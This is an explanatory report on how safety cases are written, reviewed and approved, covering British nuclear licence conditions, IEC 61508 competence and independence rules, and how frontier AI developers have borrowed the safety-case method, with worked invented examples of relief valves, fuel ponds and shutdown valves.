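# Who is competent to write a safety case, and who answers for it: engineering practice and frontier AI

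## What is a safety case, and who writes, reviews and approves it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies write them for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, military aircraft and, more recently, artificial intelligence, usually before a decision to build, switch on or release the system. Nuclear power was the first British industry to adopt the idea formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York critique of how AI researchers use the method. Until then, firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown that designs were safe by following fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics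 objected that the rules did not prompt firms to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole.

A safety case makes an argument, and checking it takes someone who understands the subject, not just an inspector who can measure a pipe against a rule. Several of the older industries therefore regulate the people behind a safety case as well as its content.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes the usual structure of a safety case in *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors that it reissued in June 2026. A claim is an assertion that the writer has to show to be true. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

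An invented example will serve for the rest of this section. A British chemical plant stores a flammable solvent in three tanks. If a tank gets hot enough the solvent boils, the pressure climbs and the tank can burst, so all three tanks vent through one shared relief valve that opens before that happens. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, gives two pieces of advice that bear on the design in HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems*. Fire is generally the worst case for a tank. And a shared relief device should cope with every tank venting at once, at a pressure below the design pressure of the weakest tank. With made-up numbers, the core of the safety case might run like this:

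- Claim: in a fire, no tank goes above its design pressure.
- Evidence: a calculation that a fire would boil off 2, 2 and 1 kilograms of vapour per second from the three tanks; a test certificate showing that the valve passes 6 kilograms per second at 0.4 bar; drawings that give the weakest tank a design pressure of 0.5 bar.
- Argument: fire makes vapour faster than any other fault the engineers could find. One fire could reach all three tanks, so the flows add up to 5 kilograms per second. The valve can pass 6, and it does so before the weakest tank reaches its limit.

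People tend to leave out the argument. Attaching the test certificate to the claim would not make a safety case, because the certificate shows only how much vapour the valve can pass, not how much it needs to pass. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template for an AI safety case, where no reasoning connected the evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

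Buhl and colleagues, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, include two more components, the objective and the scope. The scope here is three tanks and this solvent. The objective defines "safe enough", and regimes define it differently. British law requires employers to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", so our plant would also have to explain why it did not buy a bigger valve. For an AI system, Buhl and colleagues sketch a numerical objective in which the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. In both cases the developer or operator bears the burden of proof, and the system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing.

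### From the author to the regulator

The author of our safety case is a process engineer. To find how fast a tank boils she divides the heat coming in from the fire, $Q$, by the heat needed to vaporise a kilogram of solvent, $h$:

$$m = Q/h$$

She takes $h$ from a table for the pure solvent, but the plant uses a recycled mixture whose true value is a fifth lower. The vapour flow is then 5/0.8, or 6.25 kilograms per second, which is more than the valve can pass. This one wrong entry makes the claim false, even though every other line of the document is correct. The error is realistic, since HSE describes the availability and accuracy of physical property data as one of the biggest problems in sizing vents. ONR says its inspectors should also look for less technical faults, including authors who do not know the facility and expert judgement that aims at a "positive" answer.

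An independent reviewer, a competent person outside the authoring team, then checks the argument and reports on it. A reviewer who repeats the author's division using the author's table will get the same answer, even if the table is wrong. HSE's advice to use several design methods helps only if somebody also questions the inputs. A reviewer can also fail more generally, by checking that the right procedure was followed without asking whether the tanks are safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, criticised safety case audits for this, and ONR reprints his list of faults for its inspectors. It also reprints a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, that challenging a safety case takes different skills from developing one, and that organisations too often lack the skills to challenge.

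The approver is the person who decides whether the activity goes ahead. Here that is the site director, who reads a two-page summary before deciding whether solvent goes into the tanks. If she promised customers a start date before the engineer began work, the safety case exists to justify a decision she has already made. ONR lists this as a symptom of a poor safety case, along with deferring fixable shortfalls to an action plan with no firm dates. The director also has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which the engineer can only estimate. This is the risk that remains after all the safeguards, such as the chance of a bird's nest in the vent pipe on the day of a fire.

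The dutyholder is the person or organisation with the legal duty to keep the activity safe, which in our example is the company. A dutyholder may buy in the calculations, but ONR expects it to have the technical capability to understand and act on work that others produce. Dutyholders typically fail later, by letting the safety case go out of date. In our example, the plant adds a fourth tank two years on, which would contribute another 2 kilograms per second in a fire. Even on the author's original figures, the total is now 7 kilograms per second against a capacity of 6, but the company doesn't reopen the safety case because nobody has looked at it since start-up.

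At British sites that hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances, the regulator examines the operator's safety report but does not approve it. The operator sends the report to the "competent authority" (a phrase about legal powers, not skill), usually HSE together with an environment agency. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* lists the authority's duties as examining the report, telling the operator its conclusions, and prohibiting operation where the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient. Regulation 22 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* provides for communicating conclusions and, where necessary, prohibiting operation, but does not mention approval. The site director is still the approver, so a company that tells its neighbours "the regulator approved our safety report" has misdescribed the law.

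Other regimes draw this line elsewhere. ONR may set hold points, which are stages of a nuclear project where it wants confidence in the safety arrangements before work continues. Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator sometimes acts as both reviewer and decision-maker. In any of these roles, a regulator can be slow, lack a specialist in relief systems, or assess the paperwork instead of the plant. ONR tells its inspectors to look at whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety, and not to insist on any particular notation.

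### Competence, responsibility, accountability and liability

When a safety case turns out to be wrong, people ask who was responsible, and the word can mean at least four things.

According to HSE's *What is competence?*, a competent person has the right training, knowledge, skills and experience for a task and can use them to do it safely. Competence is specific to a task, so an excellent chemist may not be competent to size a relief valve. British nuclear sites call someone they have assessed as competent for a defined role a "suitably qualified and experienced person", or SQEP. Being responsible for a task means only that it is your job. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a board, a regulator or a professional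 body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or to a claim for damages.

Suppose a fire reaches the three tanks and one bursts because of the wrong value of $h$. Suppose also that the law in this case puts the duty on the company, not on any individual employee.

A relief specialist in another division of the company was competent to check the figure and would have doubted it on sight, but nobody sent her the file.

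Suppose instead that the engineer gave the task of looking up $h$ to an agency worker on a six-week contract who had never worked on a relief system. He has since moved abroad, where no one can call him in to explain himself and he is outside the law's jurisdiction.

The chief executive joined a month before the fire. She had no part in the work, never saw the safety case and could not have checked it if she had. She faces no criminal charge or civil claim, but she is accountable because the board can summon, question and dismiss her.

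The example would show liability on its own if a partnership had owned the plant. A sleeping partner who invested decades ago and has never visited the site could then have to pay the injured, even though no one would expect him to explain the valve.

These cases are extreme, and in a well-run plant one person usually combines several of the four. But this does not happen automatically. Threatening to dismiss the chief executive does not correct $h$ unless it leads her to find someone who can, and the specialist's knowledge did not help the plant while she had no part in the task.

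### Three ways of attaching people to a safety argument

Safety regimes make different choices about whom to put behind the document. They fall roughly into three groups, which can overlap.

**The organisation alone is accountable.** The company submits the safety case, and the regulator or the court deals with the company. Ireland's chemical-safety rules are close to this model. *Safety Report*, from the country's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), says an operator's report must name the relevant organisations involved in drawing it up. Holding the company accountable is a sensible starting point because it controls the budget, the maintenance and the staffing, while an individual engineer usually cannot order a bigger valve. The weakness is that everyone in our example did a small piece of the work, so each could blame someone else.

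**A named post-holder answers to the organisation or the regulator.** The plant might appoint a head of process safety whose job description includes the relief system's safety case. She can be called to explain it and can lose the post. Naming her does not by itself transfer any legal duty. Some nuclear sites give a person the title of "safety case owner", but ONR says the dutyholder keeps the legal responsibility to produce an adequate case. In AI, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that the senior managers in charge of a training run should answer for its safety case, including in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

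**A licensed individual certifies, and can lose the licence.** Here the plant could not start until a licensed engineer had signed a certificate for the relief system. An engineer who loses his licence cannot certify at another plant either, whereas a head of process safety who loses her post can take the same job elsewhere. His employer can neither grant nor withdraw the licence, which makes it somewhat easier for him to refuse to sign under pressure. But his signature covers only as much as one person can know. He can vouch for the valve on the day he inspects it, but he has no say over the fourth tank.

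### The risk documents of frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Their developers write four main kinds of document about risk, either for publication or for internal use.

A safety framework is a company-wide policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the developer's tests, their results and the safeguards. In a risk report, a developer assesses how much danger its models pose and how well its safeguards work.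 A safety case is an argument that one system is safe enough in one setting.

A safety case is easy to confuse with a framework. In the chemical plant, a framework would correspond to the company's standard for sizing relief valves. Showing that a valve meets the standard helps only if the standard is right. Buhl and colleagues say that an AI developer's safety case must likewise justify the framework's thresholds and explain why a model that stays below them poses no unacceptable risk.

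AI developers and researchers took the term "safety case" from older industries, along with much of its authority. Feakins and colleagues point out that the founding papers on AI safety cases, including Buhl and colleagues', justify the method by its use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that this justification fails if AI safety cases don't also use those fields' techniques. Their main complaint is about timing. An engineer starts a safety case with the design and maintains it until the system is scrapped, while the AI versions are mostly arguments, made once a model exists, that it is safe to deploy. The criticism is fair to much of this literature, but less so to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which in September 2026 moved the argument earlier, to the training run. In it, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits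 that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI models as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

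## What does British nuclear regulation require of the people who write safety cases?

A company needs a site licence to run a nuclear power station in Britain. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, ONR attaches conditions to each licence. Most set a goal and let the company, known as the licensee, decide how to meet it. No condition requires a safety case author to hold a particular degree or pass a national exam. The licensee has to work out what its authors need to know, check that they know it, and be able to show an inspector how it checked.

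### Conditions 12 and 14

Condition 12 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements so that only suitably qualified and experienced persons (SQEPs) do work that could affect how safely the site operates, or carry out other tasks that arise under the licence conditions. ONR's *Licence Condition 12*, a guide for inspectors reissued in January 2026, gives the condition's full text.

Condition 14 concerns documents and requires the company to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases in every phase of an installation's life, from design to decommissioning, as ONR's *LC 14* sets out. These arrangements are the procedures, job definitions and committees through which the company does the work. Condition 23 separately requires the company to produce an adequate safety case for a given operation.

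Neither text mentions authors, but ONR interprets condition 12 as covering them as well as the people who operate the plant. ONR's *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022) lists safety case authors, along with directors, managers and designers, among the people whose bad work can affect safety "in less visible ways". An operator who opens the wrong valve often finds out within minutes, but a fault that an author overlooks may not occur until years later. Under condition 14, ONR also expects the licensee's arrangements to specify which SQEPs are responsible for producing and maintaining each safety document. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) applies the competence rule to the whole supply chain and gives writing documents off site as an example, so the rule also covers an author who works in an office abroad.

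ONR inspects the licensee's system for assessing the competence of its staff and authorising reactor operators. Unlike regulators in some other regimes, it does neither itself. SQEP status is therefore a company's judgement about one person in one role. An author who moves to another site keeps her experience, but the new licensee still has to satisfy itself that she can do the new job.

### How a licensee decides that an author is competent

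Suppose a licensee stores spent fuel in a pond cooled by pumps and needs someone to write the fault analysis. This part of a safety case covers what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and what would prevent it. The pond, the engineer and the numbers below are invented, but the steps come from ONR's guidance.

The licensee begins by defining the role. It should already have identified every job that can affect nuclear safety, including office jobs and board positions, and listed them in its "nuclear baseline", a record of the structure, staffing and skills the site needs. Our author's job is to find the faults that could stop the cooling or drain the pond, calculate how long the operators would have to respond, and say which equipment or actions the site relies on.

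ONR wants the licensee to break the job into tasks and list the competencies each one needs. These include decision-making, communication and the ability to challenge other people, which ONR calls no less important than technical skill. A licensee can save effort by writing one list for a family of similar roles, but a generic list for "safety case author" may leave out what the author needs to know about ponds.

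An assessor then assesses the candidate against the list. The assessment should be valid (it predicts how the candidate would do the real job), reliable (a repeat would give the same result) and as objective as possible. ONR prefers an assessor who did not train the candidate, and the assessor must also be competent.

The choice of test matters a lot. If the pumps stop, and we ignore the heat that escapes to the air, the time until the pond boils is

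$$t = \frac{m\,c\,\Delta T}{P}$$

where $m$ is the mass of water, $c$ the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, $\Delta T$ the rise to boiling point and $P$ the heat coming from the fuel. For 1,500 tonnes of water at 30 °C and 2 megawatts of heat, the answer is about 61 hours. Most engineering graduates could do this sum. But next month the reactor will unload a batch of fuel, which is at its hottest when it first comes out, and the heat in the pond will rise to 4 megawatts. The operators would then have about 31 hours. A written exam on heat transfer would not reveal whether the candidate would notice this. A better test is to give her last year's heat figure and see if she asks what is about to go into the pond.

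If the assessment finds a gap, the licensee can train the person, supervise her, or restrict her to the tasks she can already do. ONR gives the example of an instrument engineer who may work on most of a plant's instruments but not yet on its guard lines, the circuits that shut a reactor down. A licensee can also waive training for someone who already has the knowledge, but ONR wants such waivers kept to a minimum, and the person must still pass an equivalent assessment.

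A manager then confirms her in the role. Line managers are directly responsible for their staff's competence, and the licensee should be able to confirm that a person is a SQEP before she starts work that affects safety. The licensee records her duties, qualifications, training and assessment results, with their expiry dates.

Finally, the licensee reassesses her from time to time, because people forget things, pick up bad habits and miss changes to the plant. ONR sets no general interval. The interval depends on how important the role is to safety and how often the person does the task, so an author who writes one pond analysis every five years may need more frequent checks than one who writes them all the time.

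The finished profile might look like this.

**Illustrative role profile: author, fault analysis for the fuel pond.** Candidate: mechanical engineer, nine years in oil refining, five months on site.

| The role demands | What the assessor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults that could stop cooling or drain the pond | Watched her run a practice session with two pond operators. She missed a pipe that could siphon water out | Gap. An operator attends every fault-finding session |
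| Calculating time to boiling with data that match the pond | Set an oral problem with an old heat figure. She asked for the unloading plan | Met |
| Estimating how often faults occur | Checked two of her refinery studies | Met |
| Judging whether operators would act in time | Found no experience | Gap. A human-factors specialist writes this part |
| Knowing the site's safety case procedures | Set a written test. She scored 14 out of 20, and the pass mark is 16 | Gap. Course, then a new test |
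| Reporting unwelcome results plainly | Interviewed her about a study that delayed a refinery restart | Met |
| **Decision** | | May write the analysis under a named senior analyst, but not alone. Reassess in 12 months, or sooner if the use of the pond changes |

Nine years of experience did not make her a SQEP for this role, but the licensee can still use her while it closes the gaps. The line about unwelcome results is the weakest. An author who slants her conclusions to suit the schedule can do more harm than one who fails a procedures test, but an interview is a poor way to identify her. ONR notes that there is less doubt about the validity of an assessment method when it relies less on judgement, so the behavioural skills ONR wants on the list are also the ones licensees can assess least reliably.

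### Duly authorised persons

Condition 12 also provides for a smaller group, duly authorised persons, who directly control and supervise operations that may affect plant safety. At our pond this could be the shift supervisor who decides when a pump comes out of service. She must be competent in the same sense as the author, but is subject to tighter controls. ONR expects the licensee to specify which posts need a duly authorised person, give each candidate a challenging test before appointment, and issue a letter of appointment stating any limits on what she may do. She must also know the safety case for the plant she controls.

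If ONR considers a duly authorised person unfit and notifies the licensee, the licensee must stop that person acting in that capacity. Condition 12 contains no equivalent for other suitably qualified and experienced persons (SQEPs), including safety case authors. An inspector who doubts an author's competence can challenge the document or the licensee's competence arrangements, but cannot use this clause to have the author removed.

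This seems a reasonable place for the tightest control if the worry is a wrong decision on a night shift. It is less obviously right for errors in analysis, because the supervisor relies on the author's figure of 61 hours to decide how urgently a failed pump needs repair.

### When a contractor writes the safety case

Licensees often use contractors or agency staff to write or review safety cases. Under the "intelligent customer" rule, a licensee that buys in work must be able to specify it, supervise it and judge the result. For a safety case, ONR expects the licensee to make sure that the contractor's people are SQEPs, follow a suitable method, and use the right data and assumptions. The licensee's own people should understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. They do not need to know enough to do the detailed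 analysis themselves.

At the pond, the customer has to know that hot fuel is coming and ask whether the contractor's computer model of the water includes it, but she does not have to be able to run the model herself. This division of labour is sensible because the contractor probably knows more about modelling and the licensee more about the pond. It works less well for errors hidden in the modelling, which the customer may not be able to find, so the licensee depends on its reviewers to catch them.

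The customer need not be an employee of the licensee. ONR also accepts "embedded" contractors, who come from outside firms but go through the licensee's own competence process and work to its procedures. It considers direct employment generally the most secure source of this expertise, and asks licensees to justify their balance of employees and contractors. It also asks for a contingency plan where the expertise depends on one person.

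ONR justifies the rule by arguing that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses, including the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Those examples concern contracted work in general, not the writing of safety cases. Haddon-Cave's criticism of the Nimrod safety case is more relevant, since one of his objections was to routine outsourcing to consultants who may never have seen the aircraft.

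In June 2026 ONR added to its guidance a requirement that a safety case be open about where its producers used artificial intelligence, including to draft text and compile arguments, and that the dutyholder oversee this material appropriately. The guidance otherwise made no fundamental change to the standard ONR expects of safety cases. Condition 12 refers to "persons", which most naturally means that a competent human must still take responsibility for a paragraph that a model drafted.

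### Who checks the author's work

Before review starts, the licensee sorts each safety document into a category, and the category decides how much checking it gets. ONR wants licensees to categorise by potential hazard, including the harm that could follow if the work were badly conceived or carried out, and not by the calculated risk. The reason is easy to see at the pond. The calculated risk comes out of the author's own analysis, so if she underestimated how often the pumps fail, a category based on risk would give her mistake a lighter review. (IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, also demands more independence as the stakes rise.)

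Every analysis of any importance goes to peer review. The reviewer, who can be another engineer in the same organisation, checks that the author has identified the hazards properly, that her assumptions meet accepted criteria and that her methods follow recognised procedures. The comments go back to the team that wrote the document, and ONR's inspectors may ask how the team dealt with each one.

In the higher categories, the licensee may also need an independent nuclear safety assessment. The assessors must be independent of both the group that wrote the safety case and the group that operates the plant. Operators are excluded because they may want quick approval, for example to put new fuel in the pond.

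After peer review and any independent assessment, higher-category cases go to the nuclear safety committee, a body within the licensee's arrangements that includes independent members. The committee advises the licensee but does not make the decision. ONR expects managers at an appropriate level to approve the document before the activity begins, so a manager approves the case, as the site director did at the chemical plant.

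Internal independent oversight runs alongside this sequence. It is a permanent function that examines the performance of the whole company, including whether its other checks work. The nuclear industry's own guidance on it is *Independent Oversight* (2024), from the Safety Directors Forum, a voluntary body of senior nuclear executives. The function's main purpose is to give directors assurance about safety, security and environmental performance. According to the guide, the relevant director proposes the function's mandate and someone at the very top, such as the chair or chief executive, endorses it. Its staff should be free to go anywhere and look at anything, should generally have line managers outside operations, and need a way to escalate concerns beyond those managers.

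This function can review safety cases too. Managers facing a critical or complex decision, such as whether to pass a hold point, may ask it to "concur", that is, to give an independent view on whether the decision is sound. There is now a professional qualification for oversight staff, run with the Nuclear Institute.

The licensee sets up and pays for the system in which all of these reviewers work, so they can be independent of the author and the operators but not of the company. The Safety Directors Forum says the success of an oversight function depends directly on the directors' appetite for challenge. A board that doesn't want to hear bad news about the pond can keep the oversight department but appoint people who won't report any. ONR is the main outside check, and under condition 14 it can demand copies of any safety documentation it specifies.

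### Who is legally responsible, and what the author risks

The licensee, a corporate body, has the legal duty to comply with the licence conditions. ONR says the licensee cannot delegate this overall responsibility to anyone, and that contracting work out does not reduce its legal accountability. The licensee must also be the "controlling mind" of the site, free from undue interference by a parent company. Contractors share legal accountability for the safety of their own operations on the site, but this does not replace the licensee's responsibility.

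Inside the company, the board is accountable for having enough competent people, according to the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025). At civil sites, the company holds the licence. At defence sites that work under an authorisation instead, the guide describes the "authorisee" as an accountable post-holder identified on the certificate of authorisation. This is someone in charge rather than the author of the safety case.

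If the engineer's analysis is wrong, most of the consequences come from her employer, which can supervise her more closely, take fault analysis off her list of permitted tasks, send her for retraining, or discipline her. If she works for a contractor, the licensee can refuse to have her on the next job. Conditions 12 and 14 impose no personal penalty on her, and ONR has no licence to take away from her because nobody needs one to write a safety case.

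The general law still applies to her. Section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employee to take reasonable care for the safety of people whom their work may affect, and breaching this duty is a criminal offence. An honest slip that a careful analyst could have made would probably not breach it, but entering a heat figure that she knew to be false might well do so. In the four terms from the previous section, she must be competent, is responsible for the analysis and is accountable mainly to her employer, while the company is liable for breaching the licence.

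### Where the system is weak

People most often complain that competence systems turn into paperwork. Our engineer failed her procedures test, and the profile requires her to take a course and sit a new test. Suppose she attends the course, but her manager is busy and marks the line as "met" without setting the test. The database now lists her as fully competent, but the licensee hasn't found out whether she knows the procedures. ONR warns inspectors that training does not in itself guarantee competence, that a single assessment should not "qualify" someone for as long as they stay in post, and that training records are only as good as the information entered in them.

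In the industry's own guidance, the Safety Directors Forum says that compliance arrangements added afterwards encourage a culture of appearing to comply and let hidden threats build up. It would prefer a nuclear baseline that managers use to plan staffing, since they would then have their own reason to keep it accurate. The Forum offers no measurement of how many records are wrong, but this is the judgement of people who run nuclear sites, and they have little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

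Condition 12 should keep people who don't know a facility from writing its safety case, yet ONR, drawing on previous experience, includes such authors among the symptoms of poor safety cases. This suggests that the rule sometimes fails, but doesn't show how often, or how much worse safety cases would be without it.

Several people can each be competent on paper and still share the same gap in their knowledge. ONR calls these shared gaps "fault lines" in an organisation's competence. If the author, the peer reviewer and the intelligent customer all learned to size cooling systems from the same in-house course, and the course never mentioned newly unloaded fuel, each could pass an individual assessment and all three could accept the figure of 61 hours. Checking each person against a list of competences would not reveal the gap, because the list would omit newly unloaded fuel too.

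Time pressure also weakens the reviews. ONR says that a robust safety case process depends on people seeing its steps as defences rather than obstacles, "especially when the pressure is on". Its inspectors are supposed to look for this by talking to people as well as reading files. For condition 12, they walk round the plant with SQEPs and duly authorised persons, ask them to explain their roles, and compare the answers with the written profiles. This might reveal that an author has never seen the plant, even if her training record is in order. For condition 14, they can ask authors, reviewers and committee members whether they have time to read the documents and feel able to raise problems.

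## What does IEC 61508 require, and how do its demands rise with danger and novelty?

ONR's competence rule covers the nuclear industry. In many other industries, engineers who build safety systems from electronics or software work to IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It deals with "functional safety", the part of safety that depends on these systems working correctly. HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) gives examples of such systems, from a switch that cuts power to a press when someone gets too close, to the fly-by-wire controls of an aircraft. Committees in particular industries write their own versions of IEC 61508, such as IEC 61511 for chemical plants and refineries.

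The edition in force is the second, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Its rules about people are in Part 1.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is one job a safety system does, such as closing a valve before a tank overflows. Its safety integrity level, or SIL, limits how often it may fail. There are four levels, each ten times stricter than the one below.

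| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

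The strictest figure in the right-hand column is equivalent to about one dangerous failure in 114,000 years. IEC allows no claim below the SIL 4 range for a single system, because it considers the bottom of that range the limit of what engineers can achieve with relatively complex technology.

Take an invented valve that closes automatically to stop a tank overflowing. Without it, a human error or a stuck gauge would cause an overflow about once in ten years. At the first plant the tank holds a mild cleaning fluid in a walled yard. An overflow might cause a minor injury, and the company will tolerate one every 200 years. At the second plant the tank holds a liquefied toxic gas next to a town. An overflow could kill hundreds of people, and the company will tolerate one every 200,000 years. The highest acceptable chance $p$ that the valve fails when needed is

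$$p = \frac{\text{tolerable overflows per year}}{\text{overflows per year without the valve}}$$

For the cleaning fluid this is 0.005/0.1, or 1 in 20, which is SIL 1. For the toxic gas it is 0.000005/0.1, or 1 in 20,000, which is SIL 4. (Most process engineers would treat a SIL 4 answer as a reason to change the plant, for instance by storing less gas or adding a separate safeguard.)

To be 95% confident from testing alone that a valve meets the second target, an engineer would need about 60,000 tests in a row without a failure. She can calculate how often the parts will wear out, but not how likely it is that someone specified the wrong trip level or made a mistake in the software. The standard calls these systematic failures, and IEC accepts that in general nobody can put a probability on them. IEC still lets a company claim the target if the company has met all the standard's requirements.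 A SIL claim is therefore partly a claim that competent people followed a good process.

Systematic failures also seem to cause most big accidents. *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety* (Generowicz, 2013) cites a count of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012, at least 90% of which involved several systematic failures rather than just random equipment faults.

### The competence clauses

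Clause 6 of Part 1 covers the management of functional safety. Under clause 6.2.1, an organisation must appoint one or more people to take overall responsibility for the safety system, or for whichever stages of its life the organisation handles. Clause 6.2.3 requires the organisation to identify everyone responsible for doing or checking work in those stages, and to tell them clearly what their responsibilities are.

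Clause 6.2.13 requires procedures to ensure that all these people have appropriate competence, meaning training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications "relevant to the specific duties" they perform. The procedures must also cover refreshing and reassessing that competence, and clause 6.2.15 requires the organisation to document it. *Competence Guidelines*, published by the 61508 Association, a British industry group, points out that not everyone has to be an expert in functional safety, and that someone who installs a pressure sensor, for example, has to be competent at that task.

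These clauses are stronger than those in the first edition, which only recommended competence. HSE reported in 2007 that the draft second edition made it mandatory for compliance. HSE's guide predates the change and quotes the older wording, that people "should have" the right training and experience, so a company that copies its procedures from the guide may understate what the standard now requires.

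Clause 6.2.14 lists factors that determine how much competence is enough. A company must specify competence more rigorously when a failure would do more harm, when the SIL is higher, and when the design, the design method or the application is newer. The more competence the job demands, the more closely a person's previous experience has to match the job and the technology. The list also includes the person's responsibilities, the supervision they need, and their knowledge of engineering, safety engineering and the law.

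HSE gives an example of why a close match matters. A programmer who is competent to write software for a car's engine management system may not know how a computer-controlled suspension fails. HSE would not consider her fully competent to write suspension software until she does, even though both systems belong to the same industry.

The clause's demands rise with danger and novelty, but it does not quantify them. It sets no minimum years of experience, requires no degree, and does not specify how much more rigorous a specification should be at SIL 3 than at SIL 2. Generowicz says the standards leave companies to decide how to define and assess competence. This is probably unavoidable in a document that covers both traffic lights and gas platforms, but two honest companies could staff the same project quite differently and both claim to comply.

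Novelty is the most awkward factor because a new kind of design calls for people with closely matching experience, and there may be hardly any. A company can assemble a team whose members each know part of the problem, supervise them more closely, or choose a less adventurous design. HSE also suggests looking for ways to depend less on competence. For simple systems with a dependable record in the field, IEC 61508 lets a company skip some requirements if it can justify doing so.

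### Who assesses the work

Clause 8 requires a functional safety assessment, in which one or more people investigate the work and judge whether the system is safe enough by the standard's terms. They may do this in stages, but must complete an assessment before the hazard exists, which at our second plant means before any gas goes into the tank. The assessors are independent reviewers who recommend acceptance, acceptance with conditions or rejection, but do not approve the system themselves.

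Two tables in the standard set the assessor's minimum independence. One covers the hazard analysis and later operation of the system, and bases the minimum on the worst consequence of a failure. The other covers hardware and software design, and bases it on the SIL. They appear side by side here because they follow the same pattern, but a consequence does not always lead to the SIL in the same row.

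| Hazard analysis and operation: worst consequence | Design: level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | SIL 1 | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | SIL 2 | Independent person or independent department |
| Several deaths | SIL 3 | Independent department or independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | SIL 4 | Independent organisation |

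An independent person can be a colleague who did not do the work and is not directly responsible for it. An independent organisation has separate management and resources. In the two middle rows, the choice depends mainly on familiarity. The more independent assessor is more appropriate if the company has not built anything similar before, or if the design is unusually complex or uses new technology.

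The first column is based on consequences, as ONR's categories are, so an analyst's mistake about frequency doesn't weaken the review of her own analysis. If she wrote "once in 100 years" instead of "once in 10 years" for the toxic gas, the required level would fall from SIL 4 to SIL 3, and the design might get a less independent assessor. But an independent organisation would still have to assess her analysis, because the gas could kill just as many people.

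A note in the standard allows a large company to use its own internal assessment group as the independent "organisation", if that group's management and resources are separate from those of the development team. Independent assessors also need to be competent. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *competency framework for independent safety assessors* calls for technical and auditing skills and knowledge of the system's field, and treats the ability to stay independent as a separate behavioural competence.

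### Staffing the two valves

HSE's guidance uses the example of John Smith, a fictional programmer with experience of industrial controllers. He is being assessed for a job writing software for chemical industry shutdown systems at SIL 2 or 3. As evidence of his competence, Smith offers a design he produced for a car plant. His assessor finds the design good but records that he has no specific expertise in shutdown systems.

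Suppose Smith applies to write the software for our valve. The bottom two rows of this table come from the standard, and the others are based on one reasonable reading of clause 6.2.14.

| | Cleaning fluid, SIL 1 | Toxic gas, SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the software | Smith, while a colleague who knows shutdown systems checks his work | Someone who has designed shutdown systems for similar plants on the same type of controller. Smith may write small parts under close supervision |
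| Evidence of competence | CV, the car-plant design and a short interview | Samples of past work against written criteria for each task, an interview by a specialist, and a date for reassessment |
| Who assesses the hazard analysis | An engineer from outside the project | A separate organisation |
| Who assesses the design | An engineer from outside the project | A separate organisation |

Suppose the valve uses a new type of sensor that neither company has tried. Both should look for someone who understands how the sensor fails, and the gas company should look much harder. The minimum independence does not change for either company, because the standard makes it depend on novelty only in the middle rows.

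### How companies show that their people are competent

HSE's 2007 guidance, written with the IET and the British Computer Society (BCS), sets out 15 principles for a competence management system. The main steps resemble those at a nuclear site, but some details go further. HSE wants companies to give staff the authority to refuse work they have not been assessed as competent to do. It also extends the system to managers who affect safety mainly through financial and commercial decisions, who would not appear on a list of technical roles.

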